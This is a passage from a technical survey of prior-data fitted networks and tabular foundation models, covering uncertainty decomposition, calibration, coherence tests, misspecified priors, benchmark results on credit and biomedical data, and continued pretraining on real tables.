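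*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a mathematical model of documents generated from a limited set of topics. In this model, the amount of data needed to learn the general solution does not depend on the number of topics, while memorising takes more data as topics are added. With enough topics, the general solution appears first, lasts for a while, and then gives way to the memorised one. Raventós and colleagues saw no such reversal above their threshold when they trained small networks four times as long, and they argue that undertraining alone does not explain their result. But a finite run can't rule out a later reversal, so it is unsettled whether the general solution is permanent in their setting.

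### Does this help or weaken the designer's control?

In the experiment by Raventós and colleagues, generalising beyond the list of training tasks arguably helps the designer, because the list was a sample from a broader distribution and the network recovered the rule for that distribution. Most tabular PFNs avoid this generalisation problem by drawing a new process for every table. It matters more for priors built from a small library, such as those that Türkmen and colleagues made from real tables.

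The harder case is a continuous prior that deliberately leaves out part of the possible range. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on linear functions whose coefficient vectors all had length one and pointed within a chosen angle of a fixed direction. An angle of 180 degrees would include every direction. Networks trained on narrow ranges failed outside them. When the training angle was at least about 120 degrees, or 135 with noisy labels, the networks did well in every direction, including almost exactly opposite the fixed one.

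An exact Bayesian gives the excluded directions no weight. Goddard and colleagues point out that the networks did better on those directions because they had failed to fit the Bayesian solution. The narrow prior helped within its range, where the specialised networks beat ordinary least squares when examples were scarce. The transition occurred at about the same angle in networks with two, three and ten layers. A wide range was not enough by itself, because networks trained on too few distinct vectors failed even on new tasks from the permitted directions.

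This kind of generalisation has limits. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* that a simplified transformer can combine directions from different training tasks but not add a new one. For example, if some training tasks use columns 1 and 2 and others use columns 1 and 3, the network can handle a task that uses all three, but not one that depends on column 4. This result does not explain the 120-degree threshold, because combinations of vectors from even a narrow range can produce every direction. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* that transformers struggled with new kinds of function and behaved as if they were fitting a function from training to the new examples.

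These results suggest that giving a process zero prior weight may not rule it out. Suppose a designer knows that a higher dose never lowers a response, so generates only rising curves. Given a few noisy measurements that happen to fall, an exact Bayesian would still predict a rising curve, but a trained network might predict a falling one. That would help if the designer's assumption were wrong, but here the assumption is correct, so it would defeat the purpose of the prior.

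The designer can't tell from the generator's code which of these a network will do, especially since weight decay, network size and training length can all affect how it generalises. The designer can test this by simulating tables from the excluded processes and comparing the network's predictions with those of the closest process in the prior. The experiments so far used small transformers and simple functions, so it is unknown whether current tabular models have such thresholds, or where they lie.

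## What the network's uncertainty means and how to test it

Even a network that reproduced its prior's PPD exactly would return only one distribution for each query. A forecast of 80 per cent doesn't show whether more data would change it, and events forecast at 80 per cent happen 80 per cent of the time only under certain conditions.

### Two kinds of uncertainty in one forecast

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise that more data cannot remove, such as the randomness of a coin toss when the probability of heads, θ, is known. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not yet knowing the process, here the value of θ. A PFN's forecast combines the two. Under the uniform coin prior, the forecast probability of heads is 4/5 after three heads in three tosses and also after 79 heads in 98 tosses, although θ is known much more precisely in the second case.

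If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the variance of the next toss splits exactly into two parts, both calculated under the posterior:

total variance = average of θ(1 − θ) + variance of θ

The average of θ(1 − θ) is the aleatoric part, and the variance of θ is the epistemic part. The total is 0.16 for both records. After three tosses the epistemic part is 0.027, or a sixth of the total. After 98 tosses it is 0.0016, or about one per cent.

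This split matters when choosing which data to collect next. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* points out that existing methods for choosing experiments with TabPFN use the total variance, which directs too many experiments to regions that are merely noisy. The split also matters for estimates. If a PFN predicts a median recovery time of 12 days, its output describes how much patients vary around the median, but not how far 12 days may be from the true median.

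### What calibration guarantees

Forecasts are calibrated if events forecast at 80 per cent happen 80 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The corresponding measure for intervals is coverage, the share of cases in which the interval contains the true value. A prediction interval should contain the next label, while a credible interval should contain a fixed unknown quantity, such as a median or a regression coefficient.

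The exact PPD is calibrated over datasets drawn from its own prior. Among the million simulated coins described earlier, four in five of those that started with three heads landed heads again, so a forecast of 4/5 is calibrated for that group. But the group includes nearly fair coins, which land heads about half the time, and for them the same forecast is badly overconfident. The PPD also has the lowest expected log loss over its prior, as derived earlier, and *TabMGP* (Ng, Fong and colleagues, 2026) traces this result to a theorem Aitchison published in 1975.

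The theorem's guarantee is an average over the prior, so it doesn't cover any particular process, or real datasets that the prior describes badly. A trained network also has amortization error, so even this average guarantee holds only approximately.

### How current models score

Tests of class probabilities have been encouraging. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) tested seven pretrained tabular models on features that other networks had extracted from non-tabular data, and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. On ten-class problems, six of the seven had a smaller gap than the best conventional classifier, whose gap was 0.037. Two of the models, TabICLv2 and TabDPT, had the smallest gap, 0.019, or about two percentage points.

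Prediction intervals for numerical values have been less reliable. In *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN's highest-probability regions contained the true value in 88.2 to 94.5 per cent of cases, depending on the problem. Several versions of conformal correction, which uses labelled data to adjust the regions, brought coverage to between 94.6 and 95.6 per cent. On one problem, however, even the shortest corrected regions were about twice as long as TabPFN's original regions, which had an average length of 0.92 and covered 89 per cent of cases.

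*TabReliBench* (2026) ranked models by the coverage error of their 80 per cent intervals on 81 datasets, with lower ranks being better. The average rank was 3.99 for TabICLv2, 4.52 for TabPFN-3.5 and 7.41 for BART, a conventional Bayesian method based on trees. A Bayesian construction therefore does not by itself produce good coverage, although the ranks do not measure how large the errors were.

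In *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026) compared TabPFN-2.5, a late-2025 version, with Gaussian processes in more detail. They used six mathematical functions of 4 to 40 inputs, with training sets of 10 or 40 rows per input and noise of 0.5 or 5 per cent of the target's standard deviation. They repeated each setting 20 times and scored the 95 per cent intervals on 5,000 test points. The score is the interval's width plus a penalty of 40 times the distance by which the true value falls outside it, so lower is better. The table shows the width and the penalty separately for four of the low-noise settings.

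| Function | Inputs | Training rows | Gaussian process: width + penalty | TabPFN-2.5: width + penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buckling | 4 | 40 | 0.044 + 1.523 | 0.655 + 0.001 |
| Wing Weight | 10 | 400 | 0.026 + 0.007 | 0.082 + 0.000 |
| Rosenbrock | 10 | 400 | 1.194 + 0.394 | 0.467 + 0.033 |
| Griewank | 40 | 1,600 | 0.047 + 0.000 | 0.901 + 0.068 |

On the Buckling function, the Gaussian process gave intervals that were far too narrow, while TabPFN's were wide and almost always contained the true value. On Wing Weight, TabPFN's intervals were too wide. Its typical error was 0.013, which would justify intervals about 0.05 wide if the errors followed a bell curve, but they were 0.082 wide. Hülskamp and colleagues found the same tendency in their networks on tables with little noise.

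On real data the result was split. TabPFN had the better scores on one dataset and the Gaussian process on the other.

The Rosenbrock result depends on the Gaussian process's default prior. Johnson and colleagues substantially improved the Gaussian process's results by changing the formula that sets its assumptions about how smooth functions are. Adjusting TabPFN's settings did not meaningfully improve its results. Unlike TabPFN, the Gaussian process reports noise separately from uncertainty about the function.

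### Coherence

Coherence means that today's prediction equals the average of the predictions the model expects to make after seeing more data. After three heads, the uniform coin prior gives heads a probability of 0.8. Another head would raise this to 5/6, and a tail would lower it to 4/6. The average is

0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 4/6 = 0.8

Statisticians also call this the martingale property. The exact PPD of any coin prior has it, so a network that is incoherent cannot be computing one. Coherence can therefore be tested even when a company keeps its prior secret. Priors such as O'PRIOR are an exception because their query rows can follow different rules from the context rows. The test moves an imagined query row into the context, so even the exact PPD of such a prior could fail.

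A forecast can pass the test and still be poor. For example, someone who is certain that every coin is fair will always give heads a probability of one half, however many heads come up. Those forecasts are coherent even if the coin is biased.

Now suppose a network also forecasts 0.8 after three heads, but would forecast 0.80 after another head and 0.55 after a tail. The average later forecast is 0.75, which leaves a gap, D, of 0.05. A trader can exploit this gap against a user who buys and sells at the network's forecasts:

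1. The trader sells the user a ticket for 80p that pays £1 if the fifth toss lands heads.
2. For 75p, the trader buys the user's promise to pay, after the fourth toss, whatever such a ticket is then worth.
3. After the fourth toss, the trader collects on the promise and spends the money on an identical ticket from the user.

The two tickets cancel out, so the user loses 5p however the coin lands. A user who starts with £1 and must always hold enough money for the largest payment owed can trade at most 1/(1 + D) tickets. The sure loss is then D/(1 + D), or about 4.8 per cent of the user's money when D = 0.05. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) proves that no other combination of such trades can guarantee a larger loss. With more than two outcomes, D is the largest difference, across all events, between the current forecast's probability and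 the average later forecast's probability.

### Measuring incoherence

A gap of 0.05 is more serious for a model whose forecasts barely move with new data than for one whose forecasts move a lot. Reason and colleagues therefore define an incoherence ratio. It divides the squared distance between the current forecast and the average later forecast by the average squared distance of the later forecasts from their own average. In the coin example, this is

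0.05² / (0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.20²) = 0.25

A coherent model has a ratio of 0. A ratio of 1 means the systematic shift is as large as the model's response to the data.

They measured the ratio on three regression and five classification datasets. In each round, a model predicted labels for a block of new rows, drew labels at random from those predictions, and updated on them as if they were real. Most models went through 500 rounds on each of ten random splits of the data, while TabPFN-2.5 had only 128 rounds on one split because of its cost. These are the median ratios:

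| Model | Regression | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian model (Gaussian process or logistic regression) | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Full Laplace approximation (a bell-curve posterior) | – | 0.004 |
| TabPFN-2.5, most preprocessing off | 0.102 | 0.071 |
| TabPFN-2.5, default preprocessing | 0.118 | 0.126 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.470 | 0.883 |
| BART | 0.710 | – |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.900 | 0.273 |

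TabPFN was much less coherent than the exact models and the Laplace approximation, but more coherent than the tree methods and nearest neighbours. One of its two versions had the lowest log loss on seven of the eight datasets. A formal test did not detect TabPFN's incoherence within 128 rounds, but this is weak evidence of coherence because the test needs many rounds to detect small gaps.

Some of the incoherence may come from the software around the network, because TabPFN by default refits its preprocessing whenever the context grows. On a German credit dataset, the ratio was 0.425 with default preprocessing and 0.071 with most of it turned off, but on an Australian credit dataset the default version had the lower ratio. The two versions also make different predictions before any update, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of refitting.

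In a simpler experiment with a known prior, Reason and colleagues trained a transformer neural process, a close relative of a PFN, for 400,000 steps on functions from a Gaussian process. The network's ratio was only 0.013, but their test detected incoherence in 99 per cent of tasks and never did so for the exact Gaussian process. So even with a simple prior and long training, the network's updates differed measurably from exact Bayesian ones.

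Incoherence can change decisions about which data to collect. In another experiment, which did not include TabPFN, eight approximate models chose between batches of new data in 1,000 simulated classification problems. Two standard formulas for the value of a batch always agree if the model is coherent, but for these models they disagreed on 26 to 80 per cent of decisions. Models with higher ratios tended to have more distorted values, with a rank correlation of 0.73.

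However, the ratio did not predict how much a disagreement increased log loss. The increase depended mainly on how accurate the model's predictions were. The transformer neural process and a variational Bayesian network were about equally incoherent, but a disagreement added 0.0035 nats of log loss for the transformer and 0.030 for the Bayesian network. A PFN user can therefore use a coherence check to spot possible problems, but only held-out data can show how much they matter.

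### Recovering epistemic uncertainty by simulation

Each long run of tosses that a coin network generates, as described in the previous section, gives one sample of θ. The spread of these samples over many runs is the network's epistemic uncertainty, and their distribution is called a martingale posterior. If the network's PPD is exact, this distribution equals the ordinary posterior.

Ng and colleagues extend this to tables with TabMGP. To find the uncertainty in a regression coefficient, for example, it takes these steps:

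1. Copy the features of a randomly chosen row in the table.
2. Draw a label for them from TabPFN's forecast, and add the new row to the context.
3. Repeat until the table has 500 extra rows, then calculate the coefficient from the whole table.
4. Start again from the original table, and collect 100 such coefficients.

The TabMGP paper tested the method's 95 per cent credible sets in 30 settings, 11 with simulated data and 19 with real data, using 100 datasets for each. Coverage was at least 90 per cent in 26 settings and between 78 and 87 per cent in the other four, all of which had two classes. On simulated regressions with 20 rows, the simplest alternative, which extends the table by copying whole rows, had coverage of only 46 to 66 per cent. TabMGP's coverage there was 99 or 100 per cent, so its sets were somewhat too large.

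TabMGP is slow. Each coefficient takes about 70 seconds for classification and 200 seconds for regression, so computing 100 of them one after another takes two to five and a half hours.

Coherence would guarantee that each simulated run converges, but TabPFN seems to lack it. Ng and colleagues extended a table from 100 to 1,100 rows and summed the gaps between current and expected later forecasts. The sum kept growing, which suggests TabPFN fails even a weaker condition than coherence, although the later gaps were too small to distinguish from rounding error. In practice, the estimates stabilised within 500 added rows in most settings and within 1,000 in the slower ones.

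Nagler and Rügamer (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, avoid the problem by using the PFN only for the initial forecast. They draw a label from this forecast, shift the forecast slightly towards the label with a formula that is coherent by construction, and repeat. The shifts get smaller at a rate that depends on the number of features. The procedure takes seconds, but the rate partly determines the width of the intervals. Coverage fell severely when the shifts shrank at a faster rate suited to simpler problems. The resulting epistemic uncertainty does not come purely from the generator's prior, because the procedure does not use the PFN's own way of learning from new rows.

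Nagler and Rügamer tested their 90 per cent intervals for the 90th percentile of the target on eight real datasets, using TabPFN. Coverage was 79 to 99 per cent, compared with 57 to 90 per cent for the bootstrap, which reruns TabPFN on resampled versions of the table. The true percentiles are unknown, so they substituted the predictions of a second PFN that had four times as much data. The test would therefore miss any error common to both PFNs.

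### Reading it from past updates

*Uncertainty Decomposition* derives epistemic uncertainty without simulating any data. It feeds the real rows to the network one at a time and records how far each row moves the forecast. If Δ_k is the move caused by row k, the estimated epistemic variance after n rows is V/n, where

V = (1/n) × Σ k² Δ_k²

The coin shows why this works. Under the uniform prior, toss k moves the forecast by the difference between the outcome (1 or 0) and the previous forecast, divided by k + 2. Multiplying by k roughly cancels this division, so V approaches the average squared difference between outcome and forecast, which is θ(1 − θ) for a long record. V/n is therefore approximately θ(1 − θ)/n, which is approximately the posterior variance of θ. A predictive central limit theorem generalizes this result. If the network's updates meet certain conditions, the posterior approaches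 a bell curve with variance V/n.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* tested the method with TabPFN on simulated tables with ten features. The table below shows the coverage of 95 per cent credible intervals over 50 repetitions, with the average width in brackets.

| Data | Rows | Past updates | Bootstrap | Nagler and Rügamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
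| Linear | 200 | 97% (0.39) | 93% (0.42) | 98% (0.85) |
| Linear | 1,000 | 100% (0.25) | 91% (0.30) | 100% (0.55) |
| Poisson counts | 200 | 87% (0.07) | 90% (0.13) | 30% (0.10) |
| Poisson counts | 1,000 | 98% (0.10) | 85% (0.10) | 7% (0.00) |

The intervals from past updates were usually the narrowest that kept good coverage. Nagler and Rügamer's method failed on counts, probably because its theory assumes a continuous target. The new method is also weak on small samples. With 200 rows of count data, bands meant to contain all the tested values at once did so in only 48 per cent of repetitions.

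The theorem's conditions have support only from two small coin networks, and the analysis assumes that TabPFN learns at the standard rate.

The method also fails to flag inputs far from the data as unfamiliar. For such inputs in two simulated classification problems, TabPFN gave every class about the same probability, and the method attributed nearly all of this uncertainty to noise. That could help someone who wants to keep experiments close to known cases, but it would mislead a user who relies on the method to warn about unfamiliar inputs.

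Probability intervals are another way to show epistemic uncertainty. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) shifts the log-odds of one class up and down until the model fits the labelled data noticeably worse, then reports the range of probabilities this produces. The method works with TabPFN and needs no retraining. But the permitted shift is the same for every query, so two queries with the same forecast get the same interval even if one lies far from any labelled row.

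### Testing a network before relying on it

A user can test a PFN without access to its prior or weights if they have enough labelled rows that resemble the cases it will be used on. They should split the rows into a context, a test set and a correction set.

1. **Calibration.** Group the test forecasts by probability, and compare each group's average forecast with how often the event happened. Repeat this for important subgroups, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out overall.
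2. **Coverage.** Count how many test values fall inside their 90 per cent intervals. With 100 test rows, anything from 84 to 96 per cent is compatible with correct coverage. With 1,000 rows, the range narrows to between 88 and 92 per cent.
3. **Coherence.** This matters mainly if the model will help choose what data to collect. Record a forecast, draw a label for another row from the model's own prediction, add that row to the context, and forecast again. Restart from the original context a few hundred times, and compare the average new forecast with the original one. Use the same preprocessing as in the real application.
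4. **Conformal correction.** If the intervals fail, use the correction set to adjust them. For each row in it, record how far the true value lies outside its interval, using a negative number if it lies inside. With 99 rows and a target of 90 per cent, sort these numbers and extend both ends of every new interval by the 90th smallest. For classes, a similar procedure produces sets of labels.

If new rows come from the same source as the correction set, the adjusted intervals contain the true value at least 90 per cent of the time on average, however wrong the prior is. They can still be too narrow for some groups and too wide for others. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in ensembles of classifiers, where standard corrections fix average over- or underconfidence but not the balance between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, so forecasts can remain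 overconfident where data are scarce.

Conformal correction does not fix incoherence. In the experiment by Reason and colleagues, a third formula for choosing new data was less sensitive to incoherence. It scores a batch by how far the new data are expected to move the forecast, and it disagreed with the coherent formula on only 1 to 20 per cent of decisions.

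## When real data do not resemble the prior

A prior is misspecified when real data come from a process it excludes or treats as very unlikely. This can lead to large losses, as with the earlier prior that allows only a fair or a two-headed coin, at even odds. Suppose the real coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, and its first tail comes on the tenth toss. After nine heads, the posterior probability of the two-headed coin is 512/513. The model therefore gives a tail a probability of only 1/1,026, and its log loss on the tenth toss is 6.93 nats.

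The tail also rules out the two-headed coin. From then on the model predicts 0.5 and has a loss of 0.693 nats on every toss, while a forecaster who knew the coin's bias would have an average loss of 0.325. Yet the posterior probability of the fair coin is exactly 1, so someone who looked only at the posterior would think nothing was left to learn.

Other priors recover. The table gives the forecast for heads after tosses of which exactly 90 per cent were heads.

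| Prior over the coin | 10 tosses | 100 tosses | 1,000 tosses | Eventual loss per toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair or two-headed | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| The same, plus a 90 per cent coin with weight one in a million | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.325 |
| Beta(20,20) | 0.580 | 0.786 | 0.885 | 0.325 |
| Uniform | 0.833 | 0.892 | 0.899 | 0.325 |

### When more context rescues a wrong prior

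Data can overcome a tiny prior weight but not a weight of zero. In the second row, a typical toss multiplies the odds of the 90 per cent coin over the fair one by about 1.44, so about 36 tosses overcome starting odds of 500,000 to 1 against it.

Nagler (2023) shows in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* that, under certain conditions, the exact PPD converges to the process in the prior with the smallest KL divergence from the real one. More context therefore helps as long as the prior contains a process close to the real one. In the earlier example of a benefit that starts at age 65, a prior of smooth curves can still contain a close approximation if it includes very steep ones.

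The closest process by this measure can still be a poor choice. If the real coin lands heads 999 times in 1,000, the two-headed coin seems the better description, but a single tail rules it out and leaves the model predicting 0.5. One misrecorded toss of a truly two-headed coin would do the same. Kelly, Warne and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, warn more generally that KL divergence is especially sensitive to outliers and contaminated data.

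More context also can't correct an error that the context doesn't reveal, such as reliance on the shortcut columns described earlier.

### What a frozen network learns from more rows

A trained network may not follow the exact PPD as its context grows. In their 2025 position paper, Müller and colleagues show that the original PFN architecture fails even at predicting coin tosses. Attention takes a weighted average over the context, and that average is the same for three tosses that all land heads as for thirty, so the network's prediction can't reflect the number of tosses.

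Nagler therefore analyses a trained PFN as a fixed formula that turns any table into a forecast, whether or not the result is Bayesian. The formula's error has two parts, variance and bias. Variance is how much the forecast varies across random samples of the same size. Bias, in the statistical sense, is the gap between the truth and the average forecast over many such samples.

The variance goes to zero if each row's influence shrinks fast enough as the number of rows, n, grows. If changing one row moves the forecast by at most a constant times n^(−α), the random part of the error is at most of order n^(1/2−α), which goes to zero when α is above 1/2. In a one-layer transformer, the attention weights over all rows add up to 1, so each row's influence shrinks like 1/n and the random error like 1/√n. This holds for any fixed network parameters, trained or not.

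Reducing the bias is harder. Nagler proves that if a network with this shrinking sensitivity has a bias that vanishes for a rich set of processes, its forecast must eventually depend only on rows close to the query. With enough patients in the table, replacing the labels of all patients unlike the one in question would not change such a network's forecast. Ordinary attention always leaves some weight on distant rows, so there is no reason to expect its bias to disappear. Depending only on nearby rows is not enough, since a formula that always answers "one half" also ignores distant rows and never learns anything.

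To learn from rows far from the query, a model has to assume how they relate to it, for example that the relationship is linear. These assumptions let the model use data it would otherwise waste if the prior is good, but if the prior is wrong, they cause an error that more rows do not remove.

Nagler tested the 2022 TabPFN on 500 simulated datasets with five features and a wave-shaped rule. The variance kept falling as rows were added, but the bias stopped falling at about 1,000 rows, the largest context used in the model's training. When Nagler gave the model only the rows nearest to each query, the bias kept falling beyond that point, though the variance was slightly higher.

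This result covers only one rule and an old model, and networks trained on longer contexts may level off later. TabICLv2's correction for long contexts also seems to go in the direction the theorem requires. But the result is still a reason for caution with large tables in general, because forecasts that barely change from one sample to another may all be wrong in the same way.

### Lessons from simulation-based inference

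Scientists who train networks on simulated data have studied misspecification for longer than designers of tabular models have. With real data, these scientists usually cannot check their estimates of hidden parameters, such as an infection rate, against known values.

Simulation-based inference can produce overconfident posteriors even when the simulator is right. Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, tested the main algorithms on seven problems, including gravitational waves and streams of stars. Every algorithm sometimes produced credible regions that contained the true parameters less often than they should. Averaging several networks generally reduced this problem. The tests assumed a correct simulator, so these errors come from the approximation, and a misspecified simulator would add to them.

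Hermans and colleagues argue that overconfidence does more harm than excessive caution, because it leads scientists to reject plausible values. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) repeats this argument and proposes avoiding overconfidence as a more realistic goal than a perfect posterior. But coverage can't be the only goal, because a network that ignores the data and always returns the prior has perfect coverage on simulated data.

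When the simulator is wrong, a second problem is that the network may no longer agree with MCMC. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on a model of reaction times. They gave nearly the same posterior when the model was right, but disagreed considerably when the data included occasional slow responses from mind wandering, which the model left out. MCMC still calculates the posterior that the wrong model implies, whereas a network can drift away from it because it has never trained on such data. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software package for this kind of inference, makes the same distinction.

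These errors are easy to miss because the resulting posterior can look normal. Schmitt and colleagues therefore check the data instead of the posterior. A network compresses each dataset into a few summary numbers, and training pushes the summaries of simulated datasets towards a known bell-shaped distribution. If the summaries of real data fall far outside that distribution, the user gets a warning. Training requires no real data.

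In the coin example, the posterior probability that the coin is fair is 1 after 100 tosses with 90 heads. But the prior produces exactly 90 heads in 100 tosses less than once in 10^17 simulations, so comparing the data with simulated data would reveal the mismatch.

Repairing the inference is harder than detecting the problem, and the right method depends on the cause. One approach adds a training penalty that makes the summaries of real and simulated data look alike. Elsemüller, Pratz and colleagues (2025), in *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?*, found that this helps when real data contain noise that the simulator lacks, but can fail when the prior over the parameters is wrong. The penalty removes whatever distinguishes real data from simulations, which improves the estimate if the difference is contamination. But if a designer expects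 nearly fair coins and the real coin gives 90 per cent heads, the penalty tends to remove the excess of heads, which is the evidence that should correct the prior.

A different approach uses unlabelled real data to train the network to match the exact posterior of the assumed model. By Bayes' rule, prior times likelihood divided by posterior has the same value for every parameter setting, so training can penalise variation in this value. *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (2025) reports large improvements on data outside the simulated range and says that more simulations cannot correct the bias there. This method corrects errors in the network's approximation, but the exact posterior is still wrong if the assumed model is wrong.

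A third group of methods needs extra information about real cases. *MA-SBI* (2026) uses side information, such as the instructions given to participants in a decision experiment, while RoPE needs real observations with known parameters. On the decision experiment, MA-SBI closed the whole gap between a standard network and an ideal reference, and RoPE closed 80 per cent of it. RoPE did better on an epidemic model with delayed weekend reports because those observations fully revealed the delay.

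Many robust methods also lose the speed of amortized inference. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) notes that some need the observed data during training and others need an additional model of the errors. *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference* (2026) keeps the speed by replacing the likelihood with a loss that outliers affect less. The result differs by design from the posterior of the stated model.

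Users of tabular models have an advantage here, because their data come with labels and so allow the held-out tests described earlier.

### Credit risk and biomedical data

Lending data are a demanding test because some portfolios have few defaults, and losses cluster near zero and near the full amount. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults and 27 methods on seven datasets of the share of a loan lost after default. Models trained only on synthetic tables came first in both. On defaults, TabPFN-3 had an average AUC of 0.764 and TabICLv2 0.760, against 0.750 for CatBoost, the best conventional method. On losses, TabPFN-3 explained 53.7 per cent of the variance and CatBoost 48.7 per cent.

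TabPFN-3's lead was largest in small samples. With datasets cut to 130 rows, it explained 45 per cent of the variance in losses, compared with 33 per cent for CatBoost and 17 per cent for linear regression. This is good evidence that its prior suits these data, but not that every synthetic prior would. Mitra, also trained only on synthetic tables, explained 17 per cent on the full datasets, the worst result of any model.

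Although TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 ranked borrowers well, they systematically predicted too few defaults. TabPFN-3 did so in all 14 datasets, by an average of 1.42 percentage points, and TabICLv2 did so in 13, with an average shortfall of 0.68 points. In a portfolio of 10,000 loans, a shortfall of 1.42 points means 142 more defaults than predicted. CatBoost predicted too many defaults, by 1.27 points on average. Logistic regression was almost exactly right, but largely because its fitting procedure matches the average forecast to the default rate in the training data.

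The comparison does not identify the cause, which could be misspecification, amortization error or limits on the size of the context. Baesens and colleagues point out that the error matters little for deciding which applicants to approve, but a lot for estimating a bank's total risk. They suggest recalibrating the forecasts on labelled data, which leaves the network unchanged.

Biomedical tables differ more obviously from the training data, because many have far more columns than rows. *TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada et al., 2026) tested 23 models on 94 datasets with up to 39,969 columns. TabICLv2 had the best average rank, but the top ten models, which included conventional neural networks and tree methods, did not differ significantly. The pretrained models' lead over simple baselines narrowed as the ratio of columns to rows rose. TabPFN-2.5 produced results on only 83 of the datasets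 because some runs crashed or ran out of time or memory.

TabICLv2's training tables had at most 100 columns. For the 36 datasets with more than 2,000 columns, Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues tried using principal component analysis to replace the columns with a smaller number of combinations. TabICLv2 improved on 26 datasets and completed one on which it had previously failed. TabPFN-2.5, which can already compress columns internally, improved on only 8 of 30. Making a real table resemble the training tables can therefore help without changing the prior. But these results don't show how much of the difficulty came from the prior and how much from the architecture, and the study did not include newer models built for wide tables, such as TabPFN-3.5.

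### Repairs and their price

The most direct fix is to broaden the prior. For an exact Bayesian, this adds little log loss. Suppose a designer keeps the old prior with weight 0.9 and gives the other 0.1 to new processes. The new prior gives every dataset at least 0.9 times its old probability, so the total log loss over all rows rises by at most −log 0.9, or 0.105 nats, even if the new processes never occur.

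Adding new processes to the prior hurts a network more, because the network has to learn them with limited capacity and training. The designer also has to think of the missing process. Adding shift to the prior, as O'PRIOR does, can reduce accuracy on tables without shift.

Fine-tuning adjusts the network's weights on real data from the intended use. Müller and colleagues recommend it for fields with many related datasets, where it can add knowledge the general prior lacks. Fine-tuning on each new table, as Mitra-v2 does by default, loses part of the speed that made the method attractive.

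Continued pretraining uses real tables once, before release. Garg, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Real-TabPFN*, started from the 2025 TabPFN and trained it for another 20,000 steps on 71 real tables from the public collections OpenML and Kaggle. They added a penalty to the loss,

(α/2) × ‖w − w₀‖²

where w₀ stands for the original weights, w for the current ones, and α was 0.003. The penalty limits how much of its earlier training the network forgets.

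Garg and colleagues tested the resulting model on 29 other datasets, scoring each method from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best on each dataset. The model's average score rose from 0.954 to 0.976. The choice of tables mattered more than their number. Training on about 97,000 tables from CommonCrawl, a collection of web pages, made the model worse, which they attribute to the tables' small size of about 100 rows each.

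Part of the gain may come from training on longer tables rather than on real data. The original model had trained on contexts of up to 2,048 rows, while the continued training used tables of up to 20,000 rows, and the gain grew with table size. Continuing the training on equally long synthetic tables instead would show how much of the gain comes from length alone.

Later comparisons found smaller benefits. RealTabPFN-2.5 applies the same idea to TabPFN-2.5, and TabBioMed tested both.

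| Test | Synthetic tables only | Continued on real tables |
|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, average score | 0.954 | 0.976 |
| TabBioMed, average rank (lower is better) | 8.25 | 8.05 |
| TabBioMed, median score | 0.930 | 0.926 |

In the credit comparison, Real-TabPFN ranked in the middle on defaults, as did the model it started from. TabDPT trains only on real tables, by hiding columns and predicting them from the others. It also gives the network only the rows nearest to each query, much like Nagler's repair. TabDPT had the highest average score on TabBioMed, 0.865, but was far behind the leaders on credit defaults. So far, real tables have not given a consistent advantage over a good synthetic prior.

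Real training tables may also overlap with the test data, a risk that synthetic data avoid. Garg and colleagues checked for overlap by comparing names, column headings and individual rows, and by inspecting the dataset descriptions. Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues had to examine possible overlaps on 15 of their 94 tasks.

For control over inductive bias, the greater drawback is that the written prior describes the model less completely. Recalibration changes the forecasts by a simple rule that anyone can inspect, but continued pretraining changes the weights, and the network then reflects a distribution that no program generates. The penalty keeps the new weights near the old ones, but a small change in weights can still cause a large change in some forecasts. TabDPT has no generating program, so its prior is as implicit as that of a model trained on web text.

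A designer can keep the prior explicit by using real tables only to find where the model fails, then adding the missing process to the generator and retraining. For a large model, retraining takes far more compute than continued pretraining, which Garg and colleagues did on a single consumer graphics card.

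## Causal effects, where the prior decides what the data cannot

The repairs in the previous section rely on labelled data to show where forecasts go wrong, which causal questions usually lack. A table can record the health of people who exercise, but not how healthy the same people would have been without exercise. Nobody can score a model on outcomes that never happened, so a model with a wrong causal assumption can still pass every test of predictive accuracy.

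### Two explanations for one correlation

Suppose X is how much people exercise and Y is a health score, each with a variance of 1. Wealth, U, affects health and has covariance a with exercise, but the table doesn't record it:

Y = bX + cU + noise

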